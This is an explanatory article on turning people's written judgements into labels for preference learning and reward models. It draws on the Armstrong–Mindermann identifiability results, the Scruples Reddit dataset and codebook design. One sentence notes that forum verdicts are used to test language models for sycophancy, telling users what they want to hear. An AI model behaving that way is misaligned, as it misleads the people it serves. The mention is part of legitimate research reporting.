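# Written human judgements as labels for preference learning: reliability checks and failure modes

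## Why a preference learner needs human judgements as well as behaviour

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to work out what people want and represent it in a form a computer can use. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as a driver taking one road rather than another or a paid rater clicking on the better of two chatbot answers. A program uses many such choices to build a preference model (often called a reward model), which gives higher scores to outcomes people would prefer. Developers of language models then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

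People leave a different kind of evidence when they write about one another on forums, in research papers and in the comment boxes beside ratings. A textual judgement is a written interpretation of what someone wants, values, will regret or got wrong, or of whether an act was acceptable. Textual judgements take longer to gather than clicks and are harder to check. They are still worth using because no amount of behaviour alone can determine what a person wants. Part of that claim has been proved, and a simple example illustrates the argument. Suppose Dana's employer offers her a promotion with longer hours, and she declines.

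### Scores from choices

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r(A) for the score of outcome A and r(B) for the score of outcome B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives two options with equal scores a 50 per cent chance each of being chosen. An option that leads by one point has a chance of about 73 per cent, and one that leads by three points about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. If A is Dana's present job and B is the promotion, her refusal raises r(A) relative to r(B), and that is all a model of this kind can learn from it.

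Economists use the same mathematics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for any number of options, in which the probability of an option grows with exp(value/σ), where σ is the noise level. With two options and σ = 1, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. The economic model assumes that the chooser always takes the option that is best for her, and that her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects her valuation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; NeurIPS 2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the same pattern of choice as "noisy rationality", a particular way of planning imperfectly. The same formula therefore fits an odd choice by Dana whether it reflects a hidden preference or a slip.

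*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes the assumption that raters choose in this way as ubiquitous in RLHF, although its limits are well known. The score itself also loses information. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such a model at best reduces many dimensions of value to one number.

The method can still work where people mostly know what they are doing. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Dana's choice is harder because she will face it only once or twice in her life, and fear, money and other people's expectations will affect it.

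*Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* explains why a noise term cannot account for systematic bias. It models a well-known experiment in which students first considered paying a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number and then named their own price. Suppose buyers value a keyboard at $25, give or take some random variation, and hearing a number s first shifts each buyer's price to three quarters of $25 plus one quarter of s. Over many buyers, the average price is about $31.25. As more prices are observed, it becomes less and less believable that the buyers value the keyboard at $25 and differ from that only by noise. Either they value it at $25 and are biased by anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, or they have no such bias and the keyboard is truly worth more to them after they hear a high number. These two explanations fit the prices equally well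 and are about equally complicated.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann state the problem in general form by modelling a person as a reward and a planner. The reward, R, represents what she wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner, p, represents how well or badly she pursues it, including all her biases and blind spots. The planner turns the reward into a policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation she could meet. A planner and reward fit the person if p(R) = π. Their observer, unlike any real one, knows π completely and so has nothing left to learn by watching her.

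Even a complete description of someone's behaviour is compatible with every reward. For any policy π and any reward, there is a planner that maps that reward to π. To prove this, take the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Dana may want money above all, or solitude, or her employer's ruin, and for each of these there is some way of pursuing it badly that would produce exactly the life she leads. A wrong guess about her reward can also lead to high regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best the assistant could have achieved. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does on Dana's behalf, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward that can't be ruled out.

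Researchers had met milder forms of this ambiguity before. One is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. Some others can be resolved by observing the person in enough different environments, but the ambiguity between planner and reward remains even then. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong says that nobody can infer a person's preferences without assuming something about their rationality, or infer their rationality without assuming something about their preferences.

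A researcher can assume something weaker than near-perfect choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats the person as a beginner who is still improving, and models the improvement in two ways. For each, it proves either that certain algorithms can recover something about the reward or that no such guarantee is possible. This is progress on the case of beginners, but it replaces one assumption about how people err with another.

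### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When many theories fit the data, scientists tend to choose the simplest, a habit called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing. They then give three pairs that fit any policy.

| Pair | The reward | The planner | Why the result is π |
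|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, (p_π, 0) | 0 for every action | Carries out π whatever the reward | The reward plays no part |
| Greedy, (p_g, R_π) | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Takes the highest-scoring action now | Only the action in π scores 1 |
| Anti-greedy, (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Takes the lowest-scoring action now | Only the action in π scores −1 |

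On these accounts Dana wants nothing and acts out a script, or wants at each moment exactly what she does, or hates whatever she does and does it for that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. Nobody who knew Dana would accept one, but they are nearly as simple as any pair that fits her behaviour can be. Applying p to R must produce her policy π, so a pair that fits can't be much simpler than π itself, and each degenerate pair is π plus a few lines of code.

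A similar construction starts from the sensible pair of planner and reward, the one Dana's friends would recognise. It reverses the sign of the reward and replaces the planner with one that responds to any reward as the old planner would to its negative. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair produces the same behaviour. Its program is only slightly longer, yet an assistant that served the reversed reward would give Dana what she least wants.

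Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is in fact more complicated than the degenerate ones. A full account of Dana's biases would have to quantify them and explain, for example, why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people differ. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a famous choice between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions changes what people report about their own values. Each choice made in settling these questions adds information that the policy does not contain. This variation in people's judgements is also a reason for caution when using them as labels.

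### The information argument

Armstrong's later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, gives a shorter version. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her whole policy, so nobody can infer them from the policy alone. The missing information has to come from another source.

Armstrong (2021) counts the missing part for a toy case in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*. A man bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules reward honest bids. Before each sale the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, then describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. The man bids €50 for milk after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0; for dark he bids €40 and €20. His favourite is worth €40 to him and the other kind €30. Six accounts give exactly these bids:

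| Biases | What he wants |
|---|---|
| None | Milk; also enjoys naming a price near a number he has just heard |
| Anchoring | Milk |
| Swayed by the words "sweet" and "sour" | Dark; also enjoys naming a nearby price |
| Anchoring, and swayed by the words | Dark |
| None | Dark; also enjoys chocolate more if it is "sweet", and enjoys naming a nearby price |
| Anchoring | Dark; also enjoys chocolate more if it is "sweet" |

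In four of the six accounts, the bidder prefers dark chocolate, although he always bids more for milk. His bids provide none of the log₂(6) ≈ 2.58 bits of information needed to identify the true account.

Letting the man choose the number that the announcer mentions would not settle whether he is biased. He should pick 0 and buy cheaply if he enjoys naming prices near that number, or pick his own true valuation if he knows he is prone to anchoring and wants to cancel the bias. But even if he picks his true valuation, someone could still call him unbiased by adding another odd pleasure to his reward. Armstrong argues that this explanation looks contrived to us because we already assume that people treat money as interchangeable, want more of it and regard a random number as irrelevant. A program given only bids lacks those assumptions.

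Under the information post, a reader objected that human behaviour already carries a great deal of information, most of which we usually set aside as irrelevant to beliefs and preferences. Armstrong answered that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of that behaviour, and more simply than any explanation that includes biases. A lifetime of behaviour does hold far more than 2.5 bits, but however long the record is, it can't distinguish between the pairs of preferences and decision process that fit it, because they all predict the same behaviour.

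Critics of the original paper have made a better objection by comparison with physics. The laws of nature plus a starting state contain more information than a list of everything that happened, because they also determine what would have happened under other conditions. Physicists still expect the laws to be the shorter description. Similarly, Dana's real wants and weaknesses might be the shortest program for her behaviour, in which case the degenerate pairs would be no shorter. This objection seems right, and it considerably weakens the conjecture about complexity, but it doesn't affect the first theorem. It also does little to rule out the reversed pair, which differs in length from the sensible pair by a few symbols, because changing the programming language can shift such lengths by more than that.

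### What people add without noticing

*Poker example* gives a more ordinary case than that of people who loathe everything they do. Armstrong credits it to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice is in the last round of a poker game against Bob. She holds four tens and can lose only if Bob has the one pair of cards that gives him a straight flush. Bob has been playing very confidently and has just raised. Alice can call or fold, and she calls.

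If she goes by the odds, she believes she is winning. If she goes by Bob's manner, she believes she is losing. She may want the money, or she may want to take Bob home and think that a big win would put him in the mood, in which case she wants to lose. Calling makes sense for an Alice who wants money and expects to win. It makes equal sense for an Alice who wants Bob and expects to lose. Her call rules out the other two combinations, but taken singly both desires and both beliefs remain possible. (Her belief about Bob's cards belongs to the planner, since it stands between what she wants and what she does.)

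Armstrong doubts that watching Alice for longer or asking her is sure to reveal what she wants. If she wants Bob, she might have played hard for money all evening to make his final victory more satisfying. She might also not answer truthfully, because people have strong motives to mislead others about both desire and poker. Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice we could often tell what she wants, for instance from what she does when she knows Bob's hand. They add that we could do this because we already make a huge number of assumptions about people.

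They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that behaviour cannot supply and that pick out one planner and reward from the others that would produce the same behaviour. People must share many of them, because the theorem applies to people too, and yet they often agree about who wanted what and who was being foolish. *Three anchorings* illustrates one with three pairs of chocolates, each pair alike except for one detail, which concerns a number in the first pair, an attitude in the second and a taste in the third. The detail changes the price in all three pairs, but readers will call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, and will disagree about the effect of the attitude.

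Armstrong claims that any judgement we can make about human preferences will serve as an assumption of this kind ("that was a bias", "an experience like this changes what people want"), provided that someone puts it in explicitly. A person has to supply it through supervision, because a program cannot discover it by observation. This is true even if the program can read what people write, because writing is also behaviour. Dana's policy includes every sentence she would ever write about herself, and the theorem applies to those sentences as it does to her career. A sentence counts as evidence about what she wants only once the designer decides to treat it as roughly true, and training on labels is a way of acting on that decision.

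Armstrong gives a reason to expect written judgements to be roughly accurate. In the 2019 interview, he locates preferences in people's small mental models of the world, where they tag outcomes as good, bad or mortifying. People can misreport these tags and outsiders can only guess at them, but writing is one of the few places where people reveal them. It is unknown how many judgements a learner would need (Armstrong has sketched an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario), but published psychology might already contain many. Relying on these judgements means asking humans to explain humans, which invites a regress.

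### Three accounts of Dana

Suppose three people write about Dana's refusal. One writes that she values time at home, another that she was afraid of failing and will regret it, and the third that she could not afford childcare. A label is the category, score or comparison that someone takes from a text and uses as a training target. The labels for these three texts are preference, mistake and constraint.

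A model that learns from behaviour alone would rank Dana's present job above the promotion under all three accounts. Labels let it distinguish between them. If the label is "preference", the ranking stays the same. If it is "mistake", the ranking is reversed, because Dana wanted the promotion but planned badly. If it is "constraint", the two jobs are left unranked, because she turned down a promotion without childcare and might take one that came with it. A helpful assistant would help keep her evenings free if she preferred her present job, encourage her to think again if she made a mistake, and look for a nursery if money was the obstacle.

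Each of the three writers is an author. Dana is the subject, the person whose preferences the judgement is about, and she would also be an author if she wrote her own account. The coder is the person or language model that turns the text into a label, using only the text. A coder can easily read "Afraid of failing and will regret it" as describing a mistake, but "She couldn't face it" might mean either fear or a settled dislike of the work.

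Reliability is how consistent a label is across coders, authors and occasions. Two coders would probably agree about the text on fear and regret, so the label is reliable across coders, but the three authors disagree with each other. Validity is how well a label measures what it should, which here is what Dana wants. A label can be highly reliable and still not be valid. If all three authors were ambitious colleagues who could not imagine refusing a promotion, they might all write that Dana had made a mistake, and every coder would label their texts the same way, even if she was content spending her evenings at home. This is a shared bias, an error that many authors make in the same direction, and averaging in a dozen more such colleagues would not reduce it.

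## Choosing the texts and the question they answer

Nobody asked the three people who wrote about Dana a specific question, so each answered whichever one came to mind. Anyone who collects written judgements for training has to decide who writes them and what question they answer. A collector who picks a convenient source can easily choose the question by accident. People on a forum about bad behaviour write about who is to blame, and people using a comment box under a chatbot's answer complain about that answer. They may also mention what somebody wants, but nobody asks them to.

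### Four kinds of text

Dana's own account is the obvious place to start. Only she remembers what she hoped for and feared, and she can mention things no observer saw, for example that she would have taken the job if it had come with a nursery place. But she also has the most reason to make her choice look sensible, and she may not realise that she decided out of fear. In the VICE article *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides*, about a forum where people describe their own quarrels, the psychologist Peter Ditto says that people in general "tend to give themselves the benefit of the doubt". He adds that the posters seem to convince a lot of their readers.

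A third party can catch a mistake that Dana can't see. A friend who watched her refuse two earlier offers and regret both knows something useful that a stranger who has only read her account doesn't. Five hundred strangers judging her post all rely on that same account, so if Dana left out the childcare problem, they will all miss it.

Some raters write an explanation beside a rating. For example, a paid worker might pick the shorter of two chatbot answers and note that the longer one lectured her. Her note can show whether she chose by taste, followed a rule in her instructions or misread something. But she writes it for an employer after she has chosen, so it may be a justification rather than her actual reason.

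Users who comment on an AI answer needed that answer, and they can say both what they wanted and what was wrong, as in "I asked for a vegetarian recipe and this has fish sauce in it." But they comment only on what they noticed at the time, so someone who receives a confident but wrong answer about a medicine may well thank the chatbot for it.

Researchers had tried most of these sources by early 2023, when Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 articles. Besides comparisons and ratings, they found written comments, corrections to a model's text, signals from Reddit and Stack Overflow, and emotional cues in conversation. Almost all the work on large language models used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and at least 13 articles relied on their own authors for part of the job. (Psychology papers are a further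 source, with problems of their own.)

### Wanting, erring and deserving blame

A label can easily answer the wrong question, as one short post shows. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) reproduces the story of someone who opened the door to an insurance salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor could speak, and closed the door. The poster was happy with their existing insurance and thought this had saved them both some time. A friend thought it was rude. All seven forum users who voted sided with the poster.

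We know the poster wanted to keep his insurance and not waste time because he wrote it, and the votes add nothing to that. Closing the door would have been a mistake if the visitor was selling the same cover at half the price and the poster would have liked to know. None of the seven voters had to consider that, so we can learn from their votes only that they approved of what he did.

Dana's case also shows the difference between what someone wants and what others approve of. A colleague might call her selfish for refusing a post the team needed her to fill, while agreeing that she truly preferred her evenings. Her mother might approve of the refusal and still expect her to regret it. The word "wrong" adds to the confusion because it can mean either that an act was immoral or that it served the person's own aims badly. Forum users mostly mean the first, but a preference learner needs labels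 based on the second to identify mistakes.

*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) sorted 369,161 posts from the same forum into 29 types of dilemma. About 24 per cent of posts involved a failure to do something that a friend, partner or relative wanted or expected, but voters condemned this type least. Its negative verdicts averaged 23.6 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for cheating. So a poster's sense of having done wrong and a stranger's verdict evidently measure different things.

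Another doubt is whether the forum judges an act or a person, since its standard term of blame insults someone's character. To check, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, sampled to match the census, to describe a time when they worried about having been in the wrong, and had other people rate how wrong they were. Across the 29 types, average wrongness correlated at 0.68 with the forum's average condemnation. This is decent support for treating the verdicts, in aggregate, as moral judgements. But the correlation compares averages over different stories, so it can't show that the verdict on any particular post would stay the same under different wording.

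### How Scruples turned votes into labels

The forum is r/AmItheAsshole, a section of Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with an abbreviation and usually a reason. YTA ("you're the asshole") means the poster is to blame, NTA ("not the asshole") means the other party is, ESH ("everyone sucks here") means everybody is, and NAH ("no assholes here") means nobody is. INFO is a request for more details.

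Lourie and colleagues took posts and comments from November 2018 to April 2019. A program first removed deleted, very short and otherwise unusable items, which made up 56 per cent of posts and 21 per cent of comments in a hand-checked sample. Posters sometimes edit their stories after reading the replies, which could give the verdict away, so the researchers took the original wording from a bot that copies each post. They counted only comments that replied directly to the story. The program searched each of these for a verdict, abbreviated or spelled out. If it found more than one, it took the first unless a word such as "but" or "however" stood between them. Each story's label is the verdict with the most votes, and the dataset also keeps the full tally.

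This extraction scored 0.92 out of 1 on the hand-checked comments, measured by F1, which penalises both missed and false labels. However, it keeps the verdict and discards the reason. The reason may be the valuable part for a preference learner, because that is where a commenter might write "you obviously just wanted some peace" or "you'll regret this when she moves out".

The result was 32,766 stories with 626,714 votes. The average was 19 votes per story, but the median was eight because a few stories attracted thousands. In the development set, 54.4 per cent of votes blamed the other party, 29.8 per cent the poster, 8.9 per cent nobody and 4.8 per cent everybody, while 2.1 per cent asked for more information. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) reports counts for January 2017 to August 2019 in almost the same proportions.

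These totals don't show how far people disagreed about individual stories. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor, given the exact share of the community that held each view of each story, would score only about 0.71 on F1, because the recorded votes are a small sample of the community. Suppose six in ten members would side with a poster and four in ten against. If eight of them vote independently, the more common view wins 59 per cent of the time, the vote is tied 23 per cent of the time, and the less common view wins 17 per cent or so. A single label for such a story depends heavily on chance, which is a good reason to keep the tally. The votes are also not fully independent, since commenters can read earlier replies, although the page places those replies below the reply box.

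The researchers also built a simpler set of 10,000 pairs of actions, taken mostly from story titles, and asked five crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Comparisons like this fit the Bradley-Terry formula, but the resulting score measures how acceptable an act is, not how much anyone wants to do it.

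### Who posts and votes

VICE surveyed more than 15,000 of the forum's users in August 2019, a few months after the last Scruples votes. About 77 per cent were aged 18 to 34, more than 80 per cent were white and 68 per cent lived in North America. Roughly three quarters placed themselves left of centre. Women made up 63 per cent, though women may be more likely to complete surveys. Respondents chose to take part, and just over half had never posted or commented, so the survey describes the forum's readers better than its voters.

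Most voters have never submitted a story of their own. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, counted 2.4 million users in data up to 2022. About 1.7 million had only commented and half a million had only posted, so fewer than one in ten had done both. The voters' age and gender are usually unknown, and *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* (2021) notes that a large share of posters do not state their gender either. These gaps matter because Hou and colleagues found that commenters were slightly more lenient towards posters of their own gender or a similar age.

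Scruples is now dated. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, language models that are tiny by present standards, and later projects draw on much more of the forum. Yudkin and colleagues used 11 million comments, and Hou and colleagues narrowed 37 million to the 126,716 whose writers' age and gender they could establish. The verdicts are also used for more purposes. They helped to train Delphi, a model built to give moral judgements, and Hou and colleagues cite recent work that uses the forum to test language models on moral questions and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Scruples warns that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another, and that warning still applies.

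### Asking about features and asking about violations

Anyone who commissions new judgements can choose the question, and small changes to it alter the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rulebooks for *Judging facts, judging norms*: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

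One group of crowdworkers said which of the three features an image or short text had, without seeing the rule. A program recorded a violation whenever a worker found at least one feature. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and picked the features that justified their answer. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 workers judged every item under each condition.

The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result because the rule prohibits exactly those features. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5 per cent of individual comments and 37.8 per cent of individual meals. Among meals on which the workers who judged features disagreed, it was significant for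 63 per cent. For 11 of the 12 features, the workers who judged violations were also less likely to report the feature itself.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The gap remained when they told the first group the purpose of the features, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when an error might harm someone, since a wrong verdict is unfair while a wrong description is only inaccurate. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

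The gap also affected trained models. Image and text classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts than those trained on verdicts, and they raised more false alarms. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from randomly corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

The workers all came from one platform and the rules were invented, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks, but the warning still applies. A project could ask whether Dana was afraid and whether she had doubts afterwards, and record a mistake if both answers were yes. It might record many more mistakes than a project that asked directly whether she had made one. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdict as the correct target, which is reasonable for a system meant to judge as people would. That choice is less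 clearly right here, because politeness might stop an author from saying that Dana was mistaken when she was.

### What the judgement is for

Which people to ask depends on why their judgements should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons for designers to listen to annotators, the people whose judgements go into training. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they did not know, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority model, annotators represent the public and are entitled to help decide how the system behaves, so their decision carries weight even if the designers think it is mistaken, much as the result of a fair vote does.

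| Model | Whom to ask | A question that fits | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' answers, or by agreement | Usually a single verdict, with disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
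| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, nor against the designers' answers | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement, nor against the designers' answers | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

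Scruples fits the row on a community's views because it keeps the vote counts. But the community is only the forum's own users, and nobody sampled them to represent a larger population. Treating their votes as authoritative would give Reddit users from 2019 a say over other people's lives that nobody granted them.

A label for what Dana wants is evidence about a fact, but it fits this scheme awkwardly because the fact is one person's preference. A representative sample of the public can report only what the public thinks of her, so Dana and the people who know her are better sources. Coyne suggests that a single verdict may be defensible for factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. The theorem requires each voter to be right more often than wrong and to err independently of the others, and Dana's ambitious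 colleagues meet neither condition.

Problems arise when a project mixes the models of annotation. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model from OpenAI. The researchers said they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time, which fits the extension model. Yet they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, a skill that would matter if annotators were meant to supply independent evidence. In their instructions, they asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree, but he does not test the idea.

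Coyne's remedy is to split the task into separate qualities and collect judgements on each in its own way. People with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, and a sample of the community would judge offensiveness. This costs more, and he concedes that it doesn't settle how to weigh one quality against another. For textual judgements, it means labelling separately what the subject wanted, whether she made a mistake and whether the author approves, even when all three labels come from one paragraph.

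### Whether a person wrote it

The votes in Scruples were cast before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so very few of them can be the work of a language model. A new collection can't easily match this advantage, because anyone who gathers text today has to ask whether the apparent author wrote it.

Paid writing is especially likely to involve a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), estimated that about 30 per cent of workers on a summarising task used one when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to, and adding obstacles such as disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The experiment was run in 2023. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34 per cent of research participants on an online platform said they had used a language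 model to help with open-ended survey questions. This is a share of people, not of answers, and some users may not have admitted it.

Standard screening offers little protection against AI-written responses. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that fills in whole surveys and passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Software that tries to recognise AI writing can help, but it misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. Suppose 300 of 1,000 explanations are AI-written, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the human ones. Removing everything it flags leaves 665 human texts and 60 AI-written ones, which make up about 8 per cent of the cleaned set. The writers of the 35 human texts it wrongly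 removes may also have something in common, such as a formal style or English learned at school.

Zhang and colleagues found that answers from language models were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT. If a third of the explanations in a dataset come from one or two models, the writers will seem to agree more than they do, and the labels will look reliable partly because the explanations share the models' biases. Someone who forms her own view and has a chatbot correct the grammar has still supplied a judgement, so it is worth asking writers whether they used AI for the opinion or only for the wording.

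### What to record before collecting anything

Balagopalan and colleagues urge the makers of datasets to publish the exact prompts they gave to labellers. With textual judgements more than the prompt needs recording, and most of it is hard to reconstruct later. For a study of career decisions like Dana's, the record would cover these points:

- Which question each label answers: what the subject wanted, whether the choice was a mistake by her own lights, or whether the author approves.
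- Why the author's answer should count. If it is evidence about Dana, the plan should say what gives this author knowledge of her.
- How the author knows the subject, and what the author had seen or read before writing.
- The full wording of the question and instructions, including whether authors report features such as fear and regret or give an overall verdict.
- Where the authors come from, how they were chosen and which groups are likely to be missing.
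- How many authors will judge each case, whether they can see one another's answers, and what happens to ties.
- The date of writing, the rule on AI assistance and the method of checking it.
- Which texts to exclude, with the rule fixed before anyone has seen the labels.
- Where the original text will be stored, so that another coder can go back to the reasons as well as the verdict.

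## Turning a written judgement into a label

A codebook is the set of written rules a coder follows to turn a written judgement into a label. It defines each label, gives an example of a text that earns the label and one that narrowly doesn't, and settles hard cases in advance so that a coder decides them the same way each time.

### Writing the codebook

Suppose a project's hastily written codebook contains only one question, whether Dana refused the promotion because she preferred her present job or by mistake. The text about time at home and the text about fear and regret are easy to code. The third text, which attributes the refusal to the cost of childcare, fits neither answer. A sensible coder will choose "preference", reasoning that it isn't a mistake to refuse a job she can't afford to take. The training data will then show Dana ranking her present job above the promotion, although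 the text's author never wrote that she did. Other sensible coders would choose the same label, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the error.

A better codebook asks separate questions and lets the coder answer "not stated" to any of them.

| Text | Which job does Dana want? | Was refusing a mistake by her own lights? | Did circumstances stand in her way? | Does the author approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
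| She values time at home | Her present one | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| She was afraid of failing and will regret it | The promotion | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| She could not afford childcare | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

Two thirds of the answers are "not stated", which is normal when authors have chosen their own question. The project should store these as missing, not as "no". "Unclear" needs a separate code because a second coder or the author might resolve it. For example, "She couldn't face it" bears on whether Dana made a mistake, but the text on childcare contains no opinion about regret, so rereading it won't help.

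The label in the second row depends on a rule about predicted regret. People sometimes regret choices that were right for them, so the codebook might count predicted regret as a mistake only if the author also names something that led Dana to choose wrongly, as fear did here. Another useful rule is for the coder to copy out the words that support each label, and to answer "not stated" if there are none. Coders know that Dana refused, so they may fill a gap in the text by assuming that she wanted what she chose. The label would then only repeat the behaviour it was supposed to help interpret.

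The project also has to choose the unit, the stretch of text that receives a label. A fourth text reads: "She loves her evenings, but she'd have said yes if the firm had a nursery." A coder who gives one label to the whole text has to discard half of it. Scruples used one verdict per comment, which suits a forum where people vote. If the unit is a single claim, the text yields both a preference and a constraint. If the unit is a feature, the text yields a positive mention of evenings and a note that childcare was missing, but not how the two weigh against each other. Claims seem the best unit for texts like these. Each label should record its author, because an aunt who gives ten reasons for refusing would supply ten labels, while a friend who gives one reason would supply only one.

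The next step is a pilot, in which two people separately code the same forty or so texts and then discuss every text they coded differently. Often both read the text carefully and disagreed because the codebook has a gap. They amend the codebook and try again on new texts, because the old ones shaped the new rules. They stop when agreement reaches a level set beforehand.

Once the codebook is frozen, people code a random subset of the collection without seeing any machine labels, and a language model codes the whole collection. Comparing the two sets of labels on the subset shows how often the model errs. The subset has to be random because error rates measured on texts that people found interesting or easy may not hold for the rest. A small project may not need the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that hand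 coding can still be cheaper once the time spent on training and prompts is included. It also recommends recording the model version and the prompt. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) explains that the quality of machine coding depends on how much context the prompt supplies and how that context is arranged, so the prompt should contain more than the names of the labels.

### From comments to rewards

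Robotics researchers have worked on a simpler version of this problem, in which a person watches a machine and comments on what it did, and a program turns the comment into a reward. In *Learning rewards from linguistic feedback* (2021), Sumers and colleagues used ready-made software to score each comment's sentiment, or how positive it was, and the program used the score to adjust its estimate of the reward. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) gives an example that a single score can't capture: "the start is good, but the end is bad." Sentiment would also work badly for judgements about Dana, because "She'll regret this terribly" and "It's terrible that she had no childcare" are about equally negative but need different labels.

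*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) attaches the sentiment to named features. A person compares two clips of a simulated robot in a corridor full of people, picks the better one and may explain why. A language model receives the explanation with a list of features: distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. It is instructed to label only the features that the explanation mentions, stating for each whether the person was pleased and whether the value was high or low. One person wrote that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". The model returned two positive labels, one for high distance to humans and one for low speed.

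The program then searches the preferred clip for the stretch where the robot kept farthest from people and the stretch where it moved most slowly. Training still uses the Bradley-Terry formula on the choice between clips, but adds two terms meant to raise the reward on stretches the person liked and lower it on stretches the person disliked. The person also mentioned the wall, but no label records this because distance to walls was not on the fixed list.

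A comment on one action can also be turned into a comparison with an imagined alternative. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) asked people to watch a single robot movement and suggest an improvement, such as "move farther from the stove". Their program had already learned from pairs of movements with descriptions how such phrases correspond to differences between movements. It represents movements and phrases as lists of numbers, so it can add the phrase's numbers to the movement's to get the position of an imagined movement farther from the stove. It then applies Bradley-Terry to the pair, with the imagined movement as the winner. Because the person mentioned the stove rather than speed or height, the program also infers that the imagined movement probably beats those with other improvements. In a study with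 a real robot, people rated this method 23.9 per cent higher on average than learning from comparisons, and it was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient.

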